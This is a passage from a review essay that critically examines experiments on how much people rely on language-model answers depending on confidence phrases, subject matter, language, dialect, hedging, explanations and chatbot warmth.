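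The results for single phrases are weaker still. Participants relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" 20% more often from the hesitant agent, on "I think it's" 18% more often and on "It's likely it's" 15% more often. The first figure seems to be the source of the July abstract's claim that reliance on one phrase can vary by up to 20%. If each participant saw each phrase once from each agent, each phrase's rate for each agent is based on 50 choices, and the difference between the two rates has a standard error of up to about ten points. With 20 phrases and an average difference of five points, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 20 points for one of them.

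Zhou and colleagues also found that the phrases people relied on least from the confident agent had the largest increases with the hesitant one (a correlation of −0.38). Chance would produce part of this pattern, because a phrase that happens to score low with the first agent will usually score closer to its normal rate with the second, and the difference will look like an effect of context.

### Two calibrated models that people use differently

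If the five-point gap is real, it illustrates the main argument for Rel-A.I. better than the greetings do. Zhou and colleagues ask readers to imagine that both agents are perfectly calibrated, so that each is right, for example, 60% of the time when it uses a moderate marker. A test of linguistic calibration would give both agents a perfect score.

Suppose each model gives 1,000 answers with moderate markers, 400 of them wrong. At the rates in the table, users would rely on 524 of the confident model's answers and 574 of the hesitant model's. Since users can't see which answers are right, they would accept about 210 wrong answers from the confident model and 230 from the hesitant one, even though the two sets of answers are equally accurate.

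Accepting more wrong answers doesn't necessarily leave users worse off. The hesitant model's users would also accept 30 more right answers, so under the game's scoring they would finish about 10 points ahead. If answers with moderate markers were right only 40% of the time, the numbers would be reversed and these users would finish about 10 points behind. The experiment shows that people can treat two equally calibrated models differently, but which model serves them better depends on how accurate the answers are and how many points a mistake loses.

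People can reasonably read the same phrase differently when it comes from two different models. A new user doesn't know what "I'm pretty sure" means in a given model's output, and Liu and Cohan found that the confidence behind such a phrase can shift from one task to another. The rest of a model's output is reasonable evidence about how it uses words. Reading the phrase differently is a mistake only if it means the same thing in both models.

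### The subject of the question

In the last experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave each of five agents its own subject. The questions came from MMLU, the exam used in the earlier work on how models mark their answers. They picked short questions that made sense without the multiple-choice options. One mathematics question asked how many edges a complete graph with 10 vertices has, and one religion question asked what "ajiva" means in Jain tradition. The reliance rates were as follows.

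| | College mathematics | Abstract algebra | Philosophy | World religions | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengtheners | 90.1% | 87.0% | 89.1% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| Moderate markers | 58.5% | 59.8% | 52.7% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Weakeners | 14.6% | 12.0% | 6.2% | 6.8% | 7.3% |

People relied on moderate markers an average of 59% of the time in the two mathematical subjects and 51% in the other three. This gap is about four standard errors if the choices are treated as independent, so it is less likely to be due to chance than the effect of usual confidence is. People also relied on weakeners roughly twice as often in mathematics and algebra as in the other subjects, but they relied on strengtheners slightly more in philosophy than in algebra. Zhou and colleagues' largest example for a single phrase is "I would say it's", which people relied on 17% more often in mathematics than in world religions.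 The published abstract gives 10% as the general effect of questions involving calculations, slightly more than the averages in this table show.

An earlier pilot covered a different set of subjects, with only law in common.

| | Accounting | Clinical knowledge | Psychology | Trivia | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengtheners | 85.0% | 87.5% | 89.1% | 84.5% | 83.5% |
| Moderate markers | 58.0% | 56.2% | 55.6% | 51.8% | 51.8% |
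| Weakeners | 15.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% | 8.0% | 6.5% |

The pilot's rates for law were within about two points of those in the main experiment, which is reassuring. Zhou and colleagues read the pilot as further evidence that calculation matters, because accounting involves arithmetic and some of the clinical questions asked for drug doses. They contrast these two subjects with trivia and law. But calculation can't be the whole explanation, because psychology, which they leave out of the comparison, was almost level with clinical knowledge on moderate markers and ahead of it on both strengtheners and weakeners.

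Rel-A.I. suggests that people think of AI agents as machines and so expect them to be good at arithmetic. It calls this ironic, because a chat model completes a prompt rather than computing as a calculator does. The experiment didn't ask participants for their reasons, so this explanation is untested, and there are other possibilities. Few people can find the order of an element in a group, and a search engine won't answer that as quickly as it will give the meaning of a religious term. Looking up an answer always scored zero points, but participants may still have relied more on the agent when looking it up seemed hopeless. The agents also answered different questions, unlike in the other two experiments, so the difficulty or wording of a few questions could explain part of the gap.

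Participants may also have been right to rely more on mathematical answers. If a model is more accurate in mathematics than in law, people should accept more of its mathematical answers. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure accuracy by subject, so the reliance rates don't show whether participants were adjusting sensibly or wrongly assuming that a chatbot is as reliable as a calculator. In early 2024, when the participants took part, there were good reasons to doubt a chatbot's algebra. Models have since become much better at mathematics, and a user who still rejected four in ten moderately confident answers to questions like these would probably be relying on them too little.

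## Later experiments that extend or contradict the findings

The 2024 Rel-A.I. experiments used English speakers in the United States, who made their choices without seeing the agents' answers. Later studies changed one or both of these conditions. Two kept the same basic choice but used other languages and dialects. Several others showed people whole answers, some wrong, and counted how often people accepted them.

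### The game in other languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had people play the game in English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 bilingual participants for each language pair. Each person answered 30 geography questions in each language, so the experimenters could compare that person's choices in the two languages. The markers were phrases that models had produced in each language, and five of the 30 replies were plain statements.

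People relied more on every kind of marker in Japanese than in English, including weakeners. They relied somewhat less on strengtheners in German than in English, and they treated French markers much like English ones.

Rathi and colleagues then estimated how often people would rely on a confident wrong answer. They put 7,494 MMLU questions to three models in each language, using prompts with examples that contained markers, and measured the overconfidence rate. Their measure of risk is

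risk = reliance rate for strengtheners × overconfidence rate

For GPT-4o, this gives 66.34% × 11.26% = 7.47% in English and 78.91% × 14.85% = 11.72% in Japanese. Out of 100 answers with strengtheners, users would accept about 7 wrong ones in English and about 12 in Japanese.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strengtheners | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% |
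| Overconfidence rate, GPT-4o | 11.26% | 15.97% | 15.42% | 14.85% |
| Risk, GPT-4o | 7.47% | 8.71% | 9.55% | 11.72% |
| Risk, Llama 3.1 70B | 23.64% | 23.36% | 41.10% | 41.93% |
| Risk, Llama 3.1 8B | 25.20% | 34.19% | 47.53% | 54.95% |

The difference in GPT-4o's risk between English and Japanese comes more from the model than from its users. The risk in Japanese would have been 9.85% if Japanese users had relied on strengtheners only as often as English users did, and 8.89% if the model had been as accurate in Japanese as in English.

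The product assumes that people rely on wrong confident answers as often as on right ones. This holds in the game, where nobody sees the answers, but readers of a whole answer will catch some mistakes. The product also assumes that people rely on confident answers to exam questions as often as on confident answers to questions about capitals. The Rel-A.I. experiment that varied the subject of the questions gives some support for this, since reliance on strengtheners was between 83% and 90% in all five subjects.

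Two features of the data make the comparison between languages less certain. The English reliance rate averages all three groups, while each of the other rates comes from one group. The French speakers' rate is 12 points below the English average even though they treated markers in the two languages similarly, which suggests they were more cautious in both. The Japanese speakers may have been more trusting in both. GPT-4o also included a marker in only 29% of its English replies, compared with 77% of its Japanese ones, and the experimenters dropped replies without one. The English overconfidence rate may therefore reflect an easier set of questions.

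The English rate of 66% is well below the rates of nearly 90% in the earlier games. The phrases and the participants were both different, and the paper doesn't establish which difference mattered. Either way, a reliance rate from one version of the game is a poor predictor of the rate in another.

### Why more hedging did not help in Japanese

GPT-4o used weakeners in 59% of its Japanese answers that had a marker, compared with about 4% of its English ones. This does not necessarily make the Japanese answers safer, because hedging is routine in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues found that people discounted it, relying on hedged answers more often in Japanese than the same people did in English. As with the hesitant agent in Rel-A.I., people seem to have judged a phrase against what they normally expect to hear.

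The risk measure covers only answers with strengtheners, so it can't show whether hedging helps. If a model hedged 99 of 100 answers, its score would depend entirely on the other one. A fuller measure would calculate the same product for every type of marker and weight each by how often the model uses it. For strengtheners, which made up 42% of GPT-4o's marked answers in English, this comes to about 3.1 accepted mistakes per 100 marked answers. The Japanese figure would be lower only if strengtheners made up less than about 27% of marked answers in Japanese, and accepted mistakes among hedged answers would still have to be added. The evidence that hedging protects Japanese speakers less therefore comes from the reliance rates, not the risk figures.

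### Agents that use a person's own dialect

*Not Like Us, Hunty* tested whether people rely more on an agent that talks as they do. The participants were 498 speakers of African American English and 487 people who used Queer slang. Each watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. One agent suggested answers for one video in standard American English, and another suggested answers for the other video in the participant's own dialect. Participants could use each suggestion or work out the answer themselves. Both agents used a friendly opening and expressed moderate confidence, because the experimenters expected style to matter most under those conditions.

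The researchers predicted that participants would rely more on the agent that used their dialect. Speakers of African American English instead relied slightly more on the standard agent, by 0.12 standard deviations. They also trusted it more, found it more satisfying and less frustrating, and preferred it overall. Their sense of social presence, or connection with the agent, was similar for both.

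Users of Queer slang relied on the standard agent 0.08 standard deviations more than on the slang agent, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). They trusted the two agents about equally and had no overall preference. The slang agent gave them a greater sense of social presence but frustrated them more. The abstract's claim that both groups relied more on the standard agent is too strong for this group. The effects in the two groups, 0.12 and 0.08, are also too close to show that the groups differed.

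These comparisons include only participants who recognised the dialect as intended, about 400 in each group. Many of the others may have found the imitation unconvincing, so including them might make the results look worse for the dialect agents. GPT-4 wrote the dialect phrases, and some participants objected to the imitation. One said that the agent's African American English "sounds like a joke", while a user of Queer slang enjoyed being called "diva". The experiment can't distinguish a dislike of dialect in an AI from a dislike of this imitation.

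As in the October greeting experiment, a change in the agent's style, here to Queer slang, made it seem more personable without a clear increase in reliance.

### Hedges when people can see the answer

Weakeners had a far smaller effect in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which showed people complete answers, than in the trivia game. In the game's first Marvin experiment, people relied on 86% of plain statements but only 9.5% of answers with weakeners.

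The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw AI answers with links from a fictional search engine, and half of the answers were wrong. One of these groups saw only plain statements. In the other two, a random half of the answers began with a weakener, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but...").

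People in the group without weakeners agreed with 80.9% of the AI's answers and were right 63.9% of the time. Those in the first-person group agreed with 74.8% and were right 72.8% of the time, and those in the impersonal group agreed with 77.6% and were right 67.9% of the time. People without any AI were right 74.2% of the time. Only the first-person group differed significantly from the group without weakeners. The first-person and impersonal groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, so the case for using "I" is weaker than the abstract suggests.

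Within the first-person group, people still agreed with 73.4% of the hedged answers. Much of the contrast with the game's 9.5% arises because the two studies count different things. In the medical study, someone who looks up an answer and reaches the same conclusion as the AI counts as agreeing with it, whereas in the game, choosing to look something up counts as not relying on the AI. People without the AI would have matched its answers 58.4% of the time. First-person participants said they had based their answers on the AI for 57.4% of hedged answers and 73.2% of unhedged ones. That measure is closer to the game's, but the drop is still only 16 points. The rest of the difference may come from the visible answer and its links, which gave people more to judge than an opening phrase. The experiment didn't vary these, so it can't confirm this.

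The benefit of hedging also depended on how often the AI was wrong. In the first-person group, a weakener raised people's accuracy on wrong AI answers from 43.6% to 52.0% and lowered it on right ones from 92.2% to 89.2%. Because half the answers were wrong, the net effect on accuracy was positive. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and the effects had stayed the same, randomly placed first-person weakeners would have lowered overall accuracy by about two points, and impersonal ones by about nine. Hedges need to go with the answers that are more likely to be wrong, so calibration still matters even when the aim is to change what people do.

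### Explanations and sources

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues showed 308 participants eight answers each, half of them wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. People agreed with the answers at these rates.

| Added to the answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
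| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones when nothing was added to the answers. This was probably due to the choice of questions. The experimenters used only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often matched people's own guess. Rel-A.I. would not detect this kind of over-reliance because it hides the answers.

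Sources reversed the pattern, although people clicked on one for only about a quarter of the answers that had them. Adding an explanation brought agreement with wrong answers most of the way back to its starting level. Explanations helped only when they contradicted themselves. For example, one answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million. Kim and colleagues found that people over-relied less on such answers than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or none. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had contradictions, and these had arisen naturally, so part of the difference may come from those particular questions.

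Neither experiment tested greetings or the mix of phrases an agent usually uses, so they don't contradict what Rel-A.I. found about context. But they suggest that a phrase has much less influence when it comes with an answer people can assess.

### Warmth and competence

The evidence on warmth conflicts. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and either a neutral chatbot or a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Participants saw the chatbot's answers, three of which were wrong, and could check them elsewhere.

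People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm (p = 0.030). The estimated effect roughly doubles the odds of agreeing, which would raise a 50% chance to 67%. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth specifically increases over-reliance, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057), as did the estimate for all answers together (p = 0.077). The data fit a general tendency to agree with a warm chatbot at least as well as a specific tendency to accept its mistakes. People with the warm chatbot also did not get significantly fewer of the questions it answered wrongly right themselves, perhaps because someone who rejects one wrong option can still choose another.

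Pak and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite, that a polite chatbot made people less susceptible to its errors. Politeness differs from praise and emojis, but that alone doesn't explain why politeness would protect people when praise and emojis mislead them.

*Personalized to Persuade*, by the same three researchers as *The Decision to Verify*, found no detectable effect of warmth on reliance. Its 407 participants decided whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. They then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts, and decided again. The assistant was either warm or neutral, and either related its points to the participant's work and hobbies or did not. In each of the four groups, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

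On a 100-point scale, people's confidence in the experts fell about seven points less with a warm assistant than with a neutral one when neither personalised its explanations. Personalisation alone had a similar effect, but with both warmth and personalisation, confidence fell about as much as with neither. Warmth didn't detectably change reliance. One possible reason, which the researchers suggest but didn't test, is that a wrong decision had no personal consequences, so uncertainty may have mattered little to participants. The budget also had no right answer, so a change of mind can't count as over-reliance.

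None of these results rules out the 1.68% rise in reliance in the October greeting experiment. *Personalized to Persuade* had about 100 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a change of one or two points.

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) varied chatbots' competence as well as their warmth, which Rel-A.I. didn't do. Its 115 participants had more than 2,000 exchanges with chatbots between them. The 58 assigned to the part on warmth and competence talked to chatbots with every combination of three levels of each, and rated them on seven-point scales. Going from the lowest to the highest competence raised trust by 2.3 points, while the same change in warmth raised it by 0.6. Warmth made the chatbots seem more human, but competence didn't significantly affect this.

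Kadambi and colleagues' result agrees with the Rel-A.I. regression, in which perceived competence predicted reliance much better than perceived warmth did. It is also stronger evidence that competence matters, because the experimenters controlled it. But they measured trust through ratings and didn't record whether anyone relied on an answer, so the effect of perceived competence on what people do remains untested.

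Most of the gain in trust came from raising competence or warmth to a medium level. Going from medium to maximal competence added only 0.3 points, and the same increase in warmth had no detectable effect. This may help explain why greetings do so little, since participants in both of the other 2026 experiments already rated even the neutral chatbots above the midpoint for warmth.

### What people do during a conversation

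A choice between two buttons shows little about how someone uses an answer over half an hour of work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Qinyi Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded 77 people's clicks, scrolling, typing and copying as they worked with a chatbot. Participants ranked items for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The experimenters planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers and told it to defend them.

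For the summary and the trip, a person's over-reliance score was the share of planted errors left in their final work. For the ranking, it was how much worse they did with the chatbot than without it. The researchers then cut the recordings into overlapping segments of 10 to 60 seconds, used a neural network to group similar segments, and looked for groups with unusually high or low scores.

When planning the trip, people with high scores copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and rarely edited the text. Those with low scores did so one to three times and sometimes revised what they had pasted. In the ranking task, some people with high scores went back to the chatbot before placing each item, while those with low scores read its answer and then finished on their own. People with low scores also tended to read the instructions carefully at the start. A small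 group hesitated and questioned the chatbot but accepted its errors anyway, so asking follow-up questions does not guarantee that people will catch a mistake, at least when the chatbot is instructed to stand by it.

These patterns are correlations, and part of the link with copying is built into the score, because someone who pastes a paragraph containing a planted error and doesn't edit it will have that error in their final work. Every segment is given the person's score for the whole task, so the method doesn't show that over-reliance happened during that segment. Some groups are also very small, and the one for repeatedly returning to the chatbot has only seven people.

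Liu and colleagues place Rel-A.I. among the studies that identify individual signals of over-reliance without grouping them into broader patterns of behaviour. Recordings like theirs can show whether people read, edited or checked an answer, which Rel-A.I.'s game leaves out, but they can't establish what caused a difference in behaviour, as the game can.

Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a warm or neutral chatbot and used a browser extension to record which pages they visited. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check ordinary websites, but the chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on checking. If players of the trivia game divide in a similar way, a reliance rate of 50% may be an average of one group that accepts nearly every answer and another that looks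 nearly everything up.
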